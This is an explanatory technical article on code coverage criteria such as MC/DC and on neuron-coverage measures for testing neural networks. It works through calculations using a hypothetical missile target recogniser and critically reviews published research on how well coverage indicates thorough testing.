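# Neuron coverage and other structural coverage measures as evidence that a neural network has been thoroughly tested

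## What code coverage shows for ordinary software, and what changes with a neural network

Structural coverage measures how much of a component's structure a set of tests has exercised. In ordinary software, that structure is the code, and engineers report coverage as a percentage, such as the share of statements that ran at least once during testing. Researchers have applied the idea to neural networks, which are programs that get their behaviour from training on data and are made up of small calculating units called neurons. The best-known measure, neuron coverage, is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold on at least one test. A high figure seems to show that testing was thorough, and whether it does matters a good deal when the network is part of a weapon.

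Suppose a supplier delivers a target recogniser for a guided missile. The recogniser is a neural network trained to label each object in the missile's camera images as a tank, a lorry or background. The supplier's test report gives "100% coverage". That could mean that the tests executed every line of the program that runs the network. It could also mean that every if-then choice in that program went both ways, that every neuron exceeded some threshold at least once, or that every written requirement had at least one test. These are very different claims, and the first could be true after running the network on a single image.

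### Measuring the coverage of code

A test suite is the set of inputs on which engineers test a component. For each input, they work out the expected result beforehand from what the component is supposed to do. A wrong output on a particular input is a failure, and its cause, such as a mistyped number in the code, is a fault. One fault can produce thousands of failures in service but none in testing if no test triggers it.

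Engineers measure coverage because a test cannot reveal a fault in code that it never runs. A coverage criterion lists what a test suite must exercise, so that engineers can count how many of those items it did. Statement coverage requires every executable statement to run at least once. Branch coverage, which aviation documents call decision coverage, requires every decision in the program to come out both true and false. A decision may combine several conditions, each a single true-or-false question. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) also requires the tests to show that each condition can change the decision's outcome on its own.

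For example, one decision in the software around the recogniser has two conditions. The software should report a target only if the network's score is high (A) and the object lies inside the permitted area (B). The table gives the four possible tests, the required outcome of each, and the outcomes that two faulty versions of the code would produce.

| Test | A: score high | B: inside area | Required (A and B) | Faulty code (A or B) | Faulty code (A only) |
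|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | report | report | report |
| 2 | false | true | no report | report | no report |
| 3 | true | false | no report | report | report |
| 4 | false | false | no report | no report | no report |

Test 1 alone gives full statement coverage, because the reporting statement runs. Tests 1 and 4 give full decision coverage, but both faulty versions pass them. MC/DC needs tests 1, 2 and 3. Only A changes between tests 1 and 2, only B changes between tests 1 and 3, and the outcome changes in both cases. Test 3 exposes both faulty versions, which would report targets outside the permitted area whenever the score was high.

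MC/DC is attractive because it can require few tests. For a decision with n conditions, the minimum is n + 1, whereas trying every combination takes 2ⁿ. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001), a guide published by NASA, includes an exercise on an expression with 36 inputs. Running all the combinations at 100 tests a second would take nearly 22 years, but MC/DC can be achieved with 37 tests.

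Even full MC/DC can miss simple faults. The same tutorial gives the example of a requirement to check whether a value is at most 5,000. Tests at −30,000 and 30,000 satisfy MC/DC, but code that wrongly used 500 as the limit would pass both. A similar error in the recogniser's score threshold would go undetected if the tests used only very high and very low scores. Tests at the limit and just to either side of it would find this sort of fault, but MC/DC does not require them.

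### What aviation uses coverage for

DO-178C, civil aviation's standard for airborne software, grades software by the harm a failure could do. At level A, the most critical, a failure could prevent continued safe flight and landing. Levels A to C require statement coverage, levels A and B also require decision coverage, and level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC).

The order of work matters more than the coverage percentage. Engineers first write tests from the requirements, not the code, and check that every requirement has its tests. They then run the tests and record which code was executed. Any code that did not run needs an explanation. Somebody may have forgotten a test, or the requirements may have left out something that the programmers sensibly built. The code may be dead (unreachable) or deliberately deactivated in this version of the product. It may also do something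 that nobody asked for. Testing against requirements cannot by itself rule out such unintended functions, because no requirement points to them. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, quotes DO-248C, the official commentary on the standard, which lists helping to show the absence of unintended functions as one purpose of coverage analysis.

Hayhurst and colleagues reproduce the earlier edition of the commentary, which explains why engineers should not close a coverage gap by reading the unexecuted lines and writing a test that runs them. Tests written from the code can never reveal a requirement that nobody implemented, and people who write them tend to take whatever the code does as the expected result. Such tests raise the coverage percentage but defeat the purpose of the analysis. For the same reason, under the commentary, code counts as exercised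 only if someone has also compared its behaviour with the requirement behind it.

Used properly, coverage analysis can help find a fault even when every test has passed. In one example from the tutorial, the requirement is "A, and exactly one of B and C", but the programmer has typed B in place of A. Four tests written from the requirement all give the right answer, but the analysis shows that they do not fully exercise the "exactly one of" part of the faulty code. An engineer who goes back to the requirement to write the missing test should then discover the mistake.

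In *An Empirical Evaluation of the MCDC Coverage Criterion on the HETE-2 Satellite*, Dupuy and Leveson (2000) tested the software that controlled a scientific satellite's orientation, about 6,000 lines of C. They first tested it against its specification, then added tests to reach MC/DC. Much of the code that the first round missed handled errors, such as a failed sensor, that nobody had simulated. They also found an unnecessary function and features that the specification did not mention.

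The most instructive fault concerned the solar paddles. An early version of the software recorded them as 0 for stowed and 1 for deployed. The programmers later gave each of the four paddles its own bit, so that "all deployed" became 15, but they missed several places in the code, including a decision that still checked for 1. As a result, the software used the mass properties for stowed paddles even when the paddles were deployed. The difference was too small to notice in simulation and every test passed, but a branch that never ran revealed the fault.

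Coverage work took about 40% of the total testing time, though Dupuy and Leveson acknowledge that theirs is a single case. The work was valuable because the engineers learned something each time they had to explain a gap in coverage. Reaching 100% meant only that no gaps were left to explain.

### Whether higher code coverage goes with more faults found

Code coverage predicts fault detection less well than the standards might suggest, and researchers have argued for years about how well it does. This debate is relevant to anyone who wants to use a neural network's coverage for the same purpose.

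Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, drew 31,000 random test suites from the developers' tests for five large Java programs. They used mutants in place of real faults. A mutant is a copy of a program with one small deliberate change, such as a reversed comparison, and a suite kills it if at least one of the suite's tests fails on it. Across suites of all sizes, coverage was closely correlated with the share of mutants killed. The rank correlation was between 0.79 and 0.95, where 1 means the same ordering and 0 means no relation.

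But a larger suite runs more code and kills more mutants, regardless of whether coverage itself helps. Inozemtseva and Holmes therefore compared suites with equal numbers of tests, and the correlation between coverage and mutants killed fell every time, typically to low or moderate values. It stayed between 0.46 and 0.85 for Apache POI but dropped to nearly zero for Joda Time. Stricter criteria did not help, since statement coverage, decision coverage and a close relative of MC/DC ranked the suites in almost the same order. They concluded that low coverage may indicate an inadequate suite, but high coverage does not indicate an effective one. They also doubted that aviation's MC/DC rule necessarily improves quality.

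The experiment does not fully support that doubt. The researchers acknowledge that their random test suites rarely reached very high coverage, and some earlier studies had found the relationship only at that level. A correlation also does not capture what happened on the satellite, where engineers investigated specific gaps in coverage and found faults.

At the same conference, Gopinath and colleagues presented *Code Coverage for Suite Evaluation by Developers* (2014), which seemed to report the opposite. They pointed out that developers seldom choose between many suites for one program and instead want to know whether the one they have is good. Across a large set of open-source projects, statement coverage predicted mutant kills better than block, branch or path coverage did.

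Holmes and Gopinath later worked together to resolve the conflict. In *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*, Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020) argue that holding suite size constant is a misleading way to study the question. Developers don't set out to write a fixed number of tests, and drawing tests at random from a pool resembles neither how people write them nor how automatic tools generate them. Coverage and size also rise together so closely that fixing one is bound to weaken the other's correlation with anything else.

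When the outcome is only whether a suite catches one given fault, the correlation between coverage and fault detection also cannot reach 1. Under the usual assumptions, its maximum is about 0.8 when half the suites catch the fault and 0.58 when nine in ten do. A reader who does not know this will mistake a near-perfect relationship for a moderate one. This matters most for studies of single real faults. Inozemtseva and Holmes scored each suite on thousands of mutants at once, so the objections that weaken their work are those about suite size and random drawing.

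Chen and colleagues then compared test suites chosen for coverage with random suites of the same size, using 231 real faults in Java programs. They built the coverage suites one test at a time, keeping a test only if it covered something new. These suites were more likely than the random ones to catch the fault. In a further experiment, however, they took suites that caught the fault and reduced them to smaller suites that still met the coverage criterion, and many of these no longer caught it.

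Code coverage helps testers choose which test to add next, but it is weak evidence that a finished suite is thorough. A coverage measure for neural networks would be good enough if it were as useful for choosing tests.

### What changes with a neural network

A neural network is a long calculation arranged in layers. Its inputs are numbers; for an image, they are the brightness of each pixel in each colour. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple function. A common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves a positive sum as it is and turns a negative one into zero. The result is the neuron's activation:

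activation = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

where the x's are the inputs, the w's the weights and b the bias. The activations of one layer are the inputs of the next. The last layer produces a score for each label, and the recogniser reports the label with the highest score.

Training, rather than a programmer, sets the network's weights. It begins from arbitrary values. An optimisation algorithm runs labelled examples through the network, compares the outputs with the labels, and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating this many thousands of times. For a component like the recogniser, engineers then freeze the weights and install the result. In *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, Goodloe contrasts this with programming by writing that "the data is the algorithm".

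A single neuron shows how this affects code coverage. A ReLU neuron with weights 2 and −3 and bias 0.1 turns inputs of 0.5 and 0.2 into 1.0 − 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.5. Inputs of 0.2 and 0.5 give 0.4 − 1.5 + 0.1 = −1.0, which ReLU turns into 0. The processor executes the same multiplications and additions both times. Execution can differ only at the comparison with zero, if the programmer wrote it as an if-then statement. But that statement appears once in the program, inside a loop that serves every neuron in the layer. Any ordinary image gives some neurons positive sums and others negative ones, so a single image covers both branches. This also completes MC/DC, because the decision has only one condition.

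Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, write in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that one test case can be enough for 100% coverage of a neural network, and that the classical coverage measures can no longer be used to tell a good test suite from a bad one.

If the neuron's second weight is changed from −3 to 3, inputs of 0.2 and 0.5 produce 2.0 instead of 0. The code is the same and its coverage is still 100%, but the neuron now responds to different inputs. A recogniser that reliably tells tanks from buses can run on the same code, with the same coverage, as one with random weights.

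This removes most of what made coverage analysis useful in aviation. The analysis revealed code that the tests had missed, and here they miss hardly any. The link to requirements is also lost, because nothing in a learned component's source code, in Cofer's words, "can be traced to design intent". No one can say which requirement a weight of −3 serves, whereas an engineer could expect an explanation for the check for the value 1 in the satellite's software.

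A neural network's faults can also come from its data rather than its code. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, in *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, built a network to find airport signs in camera images. They selected 500 simulated images, kept 30% for testing, and added about 50 real ones. A detection counted as correct if the network gave the right class of sign and its outline overlapped the true outline by more than half. The network passed if its rate of correct detections was at least the specified 95%, so individual failures were allowed, as they normally would not be in a test of a flight computer's arithmetic. When early versions fell short, the most common causes were too few training images for some condition and badly placed outlines in the simulated data, neither of which code coverage could have revealed.

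Dmitriev and colleagues judged that their network could meet the objectives for level D, where DO-178C requires no structural coverage. For level C and above, they list structural coverage among the objectives that are problematic for machine learning. Newer aviation standards for machine learning are meant to address this problem in other ways.

The supplier still has to test the code. A recogniser includes much conventional software, such as the routines that carry out the network's arithmetic, resize the camera image beforehand or decide afterwards which scores to act on. A fault in any of them can produce wrong results even if the network is well trained. MC/DC was designed for decisions like the rule about the permitted area in the earlier example. Dmitriev and colleagues expect conventional methods to work for the parts that are not learned. Bezzecchi and colleagues add a hazard particular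 to learned components. Engineers train a network on powerful machines and then move it to a small onboard computer, often with different software, where its outputs may differ subtly. Running the same images on both machines and comparing the outputs might reveal this, but full code coverage on the onboard computer would not.

The pattern of activations does vary from one image to another. Cofer, in *Machine Learning and the Unknown Unknowns*, observes that unintended behaviour in ordinary software is associated with something identifiable, such as particular lines of code, whereas in machine learning it may emerge from the training data. An input unlike anything in that data may cause a combination of activations that no test has produced, and so an unexpected output. Coverage measures for neural networks therefore count how many neurons the tests have driven into a given state. Sign-sign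 coverage, which adapts MC/DC, counts pairs of neurons instead. A neuron whose output was zero on every test counts as uncovered, even though the code that calculated the zero ran every time.

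## Calculating neuron coverage and its single-neuron variants

Calculating neuron coverage (NC) takes only a few lines of code, but someone first has to decide what counts as a neuron and how active it must be to count as covered. These decisions can change the result by tens of percentage points, so a supplier's figure of "95% neuron coverage" means little unless the supplier also reports them.

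### The procedure

Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, introduced NC along with a program that generates new test inputs to raise it. A year later, Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018), in *DeepGauge*, added several finer measures. All of them follow much the same procedure:

1. Fix the model version. A coverage figure belongs to one set of weights, because retraining changes what each neuron responds to.
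2. Choose the layers and decide what counts as one neuron. This sets the denominator.
3. If the measure needs it, run the training data through the network and record each neuron's lowest and highest activation. These two numbers are the neuron's training range.
4. Run the test suite and record every neuron's activation on every test.
5. Scale the activations, if the chosen rule requires it.
6. Apply the rule to find which items the tests covered.
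7. Divide the number of covered items by the total.

This procedure does not use the correct labels, so a test image adds the same coverage whether the network gets it right or wrong.

### A worked example

Suppose that one layer of the missile's target recogniser has three ReLU neurons, P, Q and R, and that each had a training range of 0 to 1. Engineers run four test images and record these activations:

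| Test image | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Tank, close | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 2. Tank, distant | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| 3. Lorry | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| 4. Empty field | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Highest activation | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.30 |

With t for the threshold, the formula for NC is:

NC = (neurons with activation > t on at least one test) / (all neurons)

At a threshold of 0, all three neurons are covered, so NC is 100%. At 0.5, only P and Q are covered, so NC is 67%. At 0.75, only P is covered, so NC is 33%.

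This calculation requires only the bottom row of the table. A supplier who keeps each neuron's highest activation can report NC at every threshold with almost no extra work.

The formula in Pei and colleagues' paper contains an error that could mislead anyone who implements it. It uses the symbol for "for all" tests, but in the text they count a neuron as covered if it exceeds the threshold on at least one test. At a threshold of 0.5, the printed formula would give 0% coverage in the example, because no neuron exceeds 0.5 on all four images.

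NC also ignores how often the tests activate a neuron. At a threshold of 0.5, two images activate P and only one activates Q, but NC counts both neurons as covered. In *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022) present DNNCov, a tool that reports these counts as well as the percentages. They argue that activating a neuron once or twice may not be enough, since nearly every test exercises nearly every neuron and the network's behaviour changes with the size of the activations.

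### How the threshold and scaling change the figure

Researchers have not settled on a threshold. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 89 papers, gives 0.5 and 0.75 as typical values. Pei and colleagues used 0, 0.25 and 0.75 for different experiments in a single paper.

Usman and colleagues measured NC at four thresholds for five networks, each on its standard test set. The three LeNet networks classify handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, ResNet20 classifies small colour photographs, and TinyTaxiNet estimates an aircraft's position relative to the runway's centre line.

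| Network | NC at 0 | NC at 0.2 | NC at 0.5 | NC at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 | 100% | 62% | 31% | 24% |
| LeNet-4 | 91% | 76% | 64% | 59% |
| LeNet-5 | 96% | 86% | 74% | 67% |
| ResNet20 | 100% | 100% | 99% | 14% |
| TinyTaxiNet | 68% | 68% | 62% | 53% |

ResNet20 has the highest coverage of the five networks at a threshold of 0.5 and the lowest at 0.75. If a contract required 90% neuron coverage without specifying a threshold, the same tests of the same network could pass or fail by a wide margin, depending on the threshold used.

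A single threshold also suits some neurons better than others. Ma and colleagues found that some neurons' activations stay close to a high average, while others have a low average and vary widely. A neuron whose activations are always small may never exceed a threshold of 0.5, however good the tests.

Scaling the activations first might seem to solve this. When a network's hidden layers and final layer produce values in different ranges, Pei and colleagues rescale each layer separately for each input:

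scaled activation = (activation − lowest in layer) / (highest in layer − lowest in layer)

On image 4, the activations 0.10, 0.25 and 0.30 become 0, 0.75 and 1. Neuron R exceeds a threshold of 0.75, although its original activation was only 0.30. Neuron Q also exceeds the threshold on image 3, where it is the most active neuron in the layer. NC at 0.75 therefore rises from 33% to 100% with no change to the network or the tests.

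The most active neuron in a layer always scores 1 after scaling, even if the whole layer has barely responded. Ma and colleagues object that the same scaled value can therefore correspond to different activation levels for different inputs. Most of their own measures instead compare each neuron's output with the range of its outputs on the training data.

One of their measures, top-k neuron coverage (TKNC), needs neither a threshold nor a training range. It counts the neurons that are among the k most active in their layer on at least one test:

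TKNC = (neurons in their layer's top k on at least one test) / (all neurons)

In the example, P is the most active neuron on images 1 and 2, Q on image 3 and R on image 4, so top-1 coverage is 100%. R is only slightly more active than Q on image 4, at 0.30 against 0.25. With k = 3, any one image would give 100%, because the layer has only three neurons.

Large layers are harder to cover under top-k coverage, since each image can add at most k neurons per layer. Ma and colleagues ran 5,000 ImageNet photographs through the ResNet-50 network and measured top-1 coverage of 26.8% and top-3 coverage of 42.3%.

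By definition, top-k neuron coverage (TKNC) cannot fall as k rises. Usman and colleagues list 89% for LeNet-1 at k = 10 but 1% at k = 1,000, so the second figure must come from a different calculation.

### What counts as one neuron

Most image recognisers contain convolutional layers, which apply small sets of weights, called filters, at every position in the image. Each filter produces a grid of activations, called a feature map, that records how strongly the filter responded at each position. An engineer can count each position in the map as a neuron or count the whole map as one neuron.

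The choice greatly changes the denominator. VGG-19, another network trained on ImageNet, has 64 filters in its first layer and applies each at 224 × 224 positions, so that layer alone produces more than 3.2 million activations. Yet both Pei and colleagues and Ma and colleagues list only 16,168 neurons for the entire network. This is exactly the total of its filters, the outputs of its pooling layers (which shrink the feature maps) and its ordinary neurons if each feature map counts once.

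If a feature map counts as one neuron, the engineer needs a rule for reducing it to a single value. For example, a map with four positions might have activations of 0.9, 0, 0 and 0. Its maximum, 0.9, exceeds a threshold of 0.5, but its average, 0.225, does not. Guo and colleagues describe a variant called filter coverage, which requires more than half the positions to be positive, so this map would not be covered under that rule either. If each position counts as a separate neuron, one of the four is covered.

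In a target recogniser, averaging a filter's outputs across positions could hide a response that taking the maximum would preserve. A distant tank occupies only a few pixels, so a filter that detects it may respond strongly at a few positions and not at all elsewhere.

Neuron counts can differ even for a small network. Pei and colleagues list 52 neurons for LeNet-1, but Usman and colleagues' percentages fit a total of 42. The extra ten are probably the final digit scores, which a program might count both before and after converting them to probabilities.

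### Dividing the training range into sections

NC treats a neuron as either covered or not, so an activation of 0.51 counts the same as one of 0.99. To capture more detail, Ma and colleagues divide each neuron's training range into k equal sections and count how many of them the tests hit. This is k-multisection neuron coverage (KMNC):

KMNC = (sections hit, summed over all neurons) / (k × number of neurons)

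The example divides each neuron's range into five sections, each 0.2 wide. P's four activations fall in four different sections. Q's fall in three, because 0.30 and 0.25 share one, and R's fall in two. The tests therefore cover 9 of the 15 sections, so KMNC is 60%.

With two sections, the same activations give 5 out of 6, or 83%. With 1,000 sections, KMNC could not exceed 0.4%, because each of the four tests can hit only one section per neuron. In general, KMNC cannot exceed the number of tests divided by k.

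This ceiling affects how published figures should be interpreted. Ma and colleagues report a KMNC of 13.5% for VGG-19 with 10,000 sections per neuron. They used 5,000 images, so the highest possible figure was 50%. When they added 5,000 deliberately altered images, KMNC rose to between 18.5% and 19.1%, but the ceiling also doubled to 100%. Any 5,000 extra images would probably have produced some of that increase.

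KMNC depends on the training range as much as on the number of sections. DNNCov lets the user choose how many training inputs to use in setting the range, and a smaller sample tends to give a narrower one. If a sample put P's highest activation at 0.8 instead of 1, the test activation of 0.90 would fall outside the range and hit no section, and KMNC would drop from 60% to 53%. An outlier can also lower KMNC. If one overexposed training image raised P's highest activation to 2.0, P's sections would become 0.4 wide, two of its test activations would share a section, and KMNC would again be 53%.

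Engineers who report a KMNC figure should therefore also give k and describe the data that set the range. They should specify whether they used the complete training set and whether they included the brightened or rotated copies often added for training. If they included the test images, no test activation could fall outside the range.

### Activations outside the training range

Ma and colleagues also wanted to know whether tests push neurons beyond their training range. Neuron boundary coverage (NBC) counts two items for each neuron, an activation above the range and one below it. Strong neuron activation coverage (SNAC) counts only activations above:

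NBC = (neurons taken above their range + neurons taken below it) / (2 × number of neurons)

SNAC = (neurons taken above their range) / (number of neurons)

NBC and SNAC are both 0% in the example, since every activation lies between 0 and 1. If a fifth image, with the sun in the frame, raised P to 1.3, NBC would be 1/6, or 17%, and SNAC would be 1/3, or 33%.

These measures are based on the idea that faults may lie in activation ranges that the training data rarely or never produced. But this makes a high figure ambiguous. Smoke or snow that was missing from the training data might push neurons beyond their training range, and so might a broken camera or random noise. Only the tests with smoke or snow help much in predicting how the recogniser will perform in its operating domain. A low figure does not necessarily mean that there is a gap in testing. Usman and colleagues interpret their low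 values as a sign that the test data closely resemble the training data.

Some neurons will exceed their training range by chance alone. MNIST has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. If the two sets are alike, the image that activates a given neuron most strongly has a one in seven chance of being a test image. SNAC should therefore be about 14% even if the tests contain nothing unusual. Ma and colleagues measured 13.5% on LeNet-4 and 14.9% on LeNet-5. A supplier can calculate this baseline for any project by dividing the number of test images by the number of test and training images combined.

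Most of these activations also fall only slightly outside the neuron's range. When Ma and colleagues widened each neuron's range by half a standard deviation at each end, NBC on LeNet-4 fell from 9.1% to 0.7%.

The baseline doesn't explain every result. Ma and colleagues measured SNAC of 38.5% on LeNet-1, while Usman and colleagues measured 0.87% with the same data and network design. The networks had different weights, but a gap this wide suggests that the two programs also calculated coverage differently. Coverage figures from different tools may not be comparable, even when the measure has the same name.

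NBC has a further problem with ReLU neurons, whose activations cannot be negative. If a neuron was at zero on any training image, no test can take it below its training range. All three neurons in the example were at zero on at least one training image, so NBC could not exceed 50% however many tests the engineers ran. Ma and colleagues found lower boundaries harder to cover than upper ones on most of their networks, and suggest ReLU as the likely reason.

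### How quickly neuron coverage saturates

NC can only rise as engineers add tests, and once it reaches 100%, a small test suite scores the same as a much larger one. Sun, Huang and Kroening (2018) reported in *Testing Deep Neural Networks* that a few inputs from the training data could achieve full coverage. Sekhon and Fleming (2019), in *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning*, summarise those experiments as showing that 25 random inputs bring coverage close to 100%.

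That summary omits how the experimenters treated inactive neurons. *Coverage Testing of Deep Learning Models using Dataset Characterization* (Mani, Tamilselvam and colleagues, 2019) reports that the 25 inputs were MNIST test images and that the experimenters sampled a value between 0 and 0.1 for each inactive neuron. If "neuron" here means a pixel in the input layer, they added faint noise to the images, but if it means a neuron deeper in the network, some of the coverage came from the sampled values rather than the images. Either way, the result does not show that 25 unaltered images are enough.

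Sekhon and Fleming obtained an even more extreme result on LeNet-1, where two inputs were enough for full coverage at a threshold of 0. These were inputs on which several networks disagreed, rather than random ones, but Sekhon and Fleming explain that most inputs activate all of this network's neurons anyway. They also report that ten random inputs covered an average of only 30.5% across three LeNet networks, again at a threshold of 0. That figure is hard to reconcile with their explanation. It is also exactly the average of the figures that Pei and colleagues published for the same three designs at a threshold of 0.75, so the threshold stated for the random inputs is probably wrong.

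Coverage grows far more slowly at higher thresholds. At a threshold of 0.75, Pei and colleagues found that ten random images covered between 26% and 33% of the neurons in the LeNet networks, and no more than 1.5% in three much larger ImageNet networks. All 10,000 MNIST test images covered between 58% and 84% of the LeNet neurons, roughly two to three times as many as ten images did. Saturation is therefore mainly a problem at low thresholds, especially in small networks.

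A more serious concern is that NC may saturate on tests that lack variety. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2021) gives an example in which images of the digit 1 alone cover both of two neurons, so images of the other nine digits could add nothing to NC. Similarly, a test suite for the recogniser that contained only images of tanks might reach the same NC as one that also included lorries and empty fields.

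Pei and colleagues offer some evidence in NC's favour. They compared pairs of MNIST images on LeNet-5, where each image activated about 84 of the 268 neurons. Two images of the same digit shared about 74 active neurons, while two images of different digits shared about 46. A second image therefore covered about 38 new neurons if it showed a different digit and about 10 if it showed the same one. NC responds to variety at first, but stops doing so as the uncovered neurons run out.

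### Neurons that no realistic input can activate

At the other extreme, coverage may stay below 100% because some neurons never activate, whatever the input. Simple arithmetic can sometimes prove that a neuron is one of these. Suppose a ReLU neuron receives two pixel values between 0 and 1, with weights of 2 and −3 and a bias of −2.5. Its sum is greatest when the first pixel is 1 and the second is 0, but even then it is 2 − 2.5 = −0.5. ReLU turns this into zero, so no image can activate the neuron.

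It is harder to tell whether a neuron deeper in the network can be activated at all. It might need a combination of activations that the earlier layers never produce. Or it might respond only to an image that looks like static, which no camera would record. Engineers could raise coverage by generating such an image, but they would learn little from it about how the recogniser performs in use.

Pei and colleagues found some neurons very hard to activate in fully connected layers, where each neuron receives every output of the previous layer. They left these layers out when they timed how quickly their program could reach 100% coverage on image networks. In VGG-19, the fully connected layers contain 9,192 of the 16,168 neurons, so 100% coverage meant activating fewer than half of the network's neurons.

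Unreachable neurons can also distort KMNC. Usman and colleagues found that TinyTaxiNet had KMNC of only 62% with ten sections per neuron, and suggested that its simulated test images may not exercise enough different activations. Unreachable neurons could also explain the low score. TinyTaxiNet's NC was 68% at a threshold of 0, which means the 7,386 test images activated 23 of its 34 neurons and never activated the other 11. If those 11 were also inactive throughout training, and the tool counted their sections as missed, KMNC could not have exceeded 68%. The tests would then have covered about 92% of the sections of the other 23 neurons.

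When tests leave some code unexecuted, an engineer can look for an explanation in the requirement that the code implements, but an inactive neuron has no such requirement. The tests may have missed inputs that would activate the neuron, or there may be no such inputs, and the coverage figure is the same in both cases.

Usman and colleagues suggest that developers could remove neurons that tests never cover. This is harmless if a neuron is zero for every possible input. If it is zero only on the tests, removing it could change the network's answers on inputs that the tests missed. Deleting neurons would also raise coverage without any new tests. For TinyTaxiNet, deleting the 11 inactive neurons would raise NC at a threshold of 0 from 68% to 100%.

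## Measuring interactions between neurons

Neuron coverage (NC) and its variants treat each neuron separately, but a network's decision depends on which neurons are active together. Suppose one neuron in the missile's target recogniser responds to tracks and another to a gun barrel, although real neurons seldom correspond so neatly to things people can name. A photograph of a bulldozer activates the first and a photograph of a towed gun activates the second, so NC counts both as covered. But no test has activated the two together, as a photograph of a tank would, so the next layer's response to that combination is untested.

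Researchers have proposed criteria that count pairs, groups or chains of neurons instead of single neurons. These are harder to satisfy than neuron coverage, and most require too much computation to use on a large network.

### Pairs of neurons in adjacent layers

The closest adaptation of MC/DC is in *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks*, which Sun, Huang and colleagues presented in 2019. Three of the six authors worked at the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, and the Ministry of Defence paid for part of the research. The authors say the paper does not represent the ministry's views or policy, so a supplier cannot cite it as official endorsement.

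Sun and colleagues treat a neuron as the decision in MC/DC and the neurons that feed it from the previous layer as its conditions. Each item to cover is therefore a pair of neurons in adjacent layers, and covering it takes two tests. Between those tests, a neuron may switch on or off, which the authors call a sign change because the sum it calculates before ReLU changes sign. Or its value may change by an amount that the engineers have chosen to regard as significant. This gives four criteria:

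| Criterion | In the earlier layer | The later neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-sign (SS) | The chosen neuron switches and no other does | Switches |
| Value-sign (VS) | The chosen neuron's value changes significantly and no neuron switches | Switches |
| Sign-value (SV) | The chosen neuron switches and no other does | Changes significantly in value without switching |
| Value-value (VV) | The chosen neuron's value changes significantly and no neuron switches | Changes significantly in value without switching |

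For each criterion, coverage is the number of covered pairs divided by the number of all pairs.

Sun and colleagues illustrate sign-sign coverage with a tiny two-input network. Three of its neurons, labelled F, G and H here, feed a fourth, labelled J. The table gives each neuron's sum before ReLU. Negative sums become zero before they reach J, and a sum of exactly zero counts as on.

| Test input | F | G | H | J = 2F − 7G + H |
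|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0) | 0.4 (on) | 0 (on) | −0.1 (off) | 0.8 (on) |
| (0, −1) | −1 (off) | 2 (on) | −1 (off) | −14 (off) |

F switches, G and H do not, and J switches, so these two tests cover the pair F–J.

However, F did not cause the switch. If F had gone to zero while G stayed at zero, J's sum would have been zero, which still counts as on. J switched off because G rose from 0 to 2, and sign-sign coverage does not count that rise as a change because G was on both times. In MC/DC the other conditions can be held fixed, since each is only true or false. In sign-sign coverage the other neurons only have to stay on or stay off, so their values can still change. The 2018 review *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* makes the general point that sign-sign coverage cannot catch every interaction between layers, because neurons' outputs are continuous. A covered pair is therefore weaker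 evidence of cause and effect than a covered condition in code.

### Searching for pairs of tests

Two ordinary photographs usually switch many neurons at once, so they seldom cover a pair. Sun and colleagues generate suitable tests instead. For small networks they use linear programming, a standard method for finding the best solution to a set of linear equations and inequalities. It works here because a ReLU network is linear as long as no neuron switches:

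1. Run an existing test image and record which neurons are on.
2. Write the network's calculation as linear equations, with the required neurons switched and the rest of the earlier layer held on or off as before.
3. Ask the solver for an input that satisfies the equations and differs as little as possible from the original image.

The solver will find such an input if one exists that also keeps the starting image's on/off pattern in the layers before the pair. That pattern must stay fixed to keep the equations linear, so a failed search from one image does not prove that the pair is impossible to cover.

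Each solution took less than a second on a laptop, but one of the test networks, with 378 neurons in five hidden layers, had 22,852 pairs between those layers. At one solution per pair, the search would take about four and a half hours. To shorten it, Sun and colleagues tried pairing each later neuron with only the ten earlier neurons that had the largest weights. That left 3,020 pairs in this network, and the results changed by only a few percentage points across the ten networks they tested.

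The solver cannot handle millions of neurons, so a gradient search replaces it for large networks. The search begins with an image and a slightly altered copy. It moves the copy closer to the original if too many other neurons have switched, and further away otherwise. It stops after a fixed number of steps, whether or not it has found a suitable pair of tests.

### What the pair criteria revealed

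Sun and colleagues trained ten small networks on MNIST and generated tests for each. Sign-sign coverage ranged from 86.7% to 100%, and between 5.8% and 18.9% of the test pairs contained an adversarial example, an image changed slightly so that the network gets it wrong. They regard this as evidence that the criteria are useful. But they had set the solver to keep every change as small as possible, which is also a way to search for adversarial examples. Without running the same solver with no coverage target, nobody can tell how much the criterion contributed to finding them.

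Value-sign coverage, as tested, was also less demanding than it looks. Sun and colleagues did not specify how large a change in the earlier neuron had to be to count as significant, partly to speed up the experiments. Two tests could then cover a later neuron's pairs with the whole earlier layer at once, as long as the later neuron switched between the tests and no neuron in the earlier layer did. This may be why value-sign coverage reached 100% on nine of the ten networks.

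On a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, sign-sign coverage exceeded 90%, and 84% of the generated tests were adversarial. The evaluation of VGG16, a large ImageNet network, used only 2,000 sampled pairs, with arbitrary groups of neurons in place of the single earlier neuron, so it did not measure coverage of the whole network. Between 10.5% and 14.6% of those tests were adversarial.

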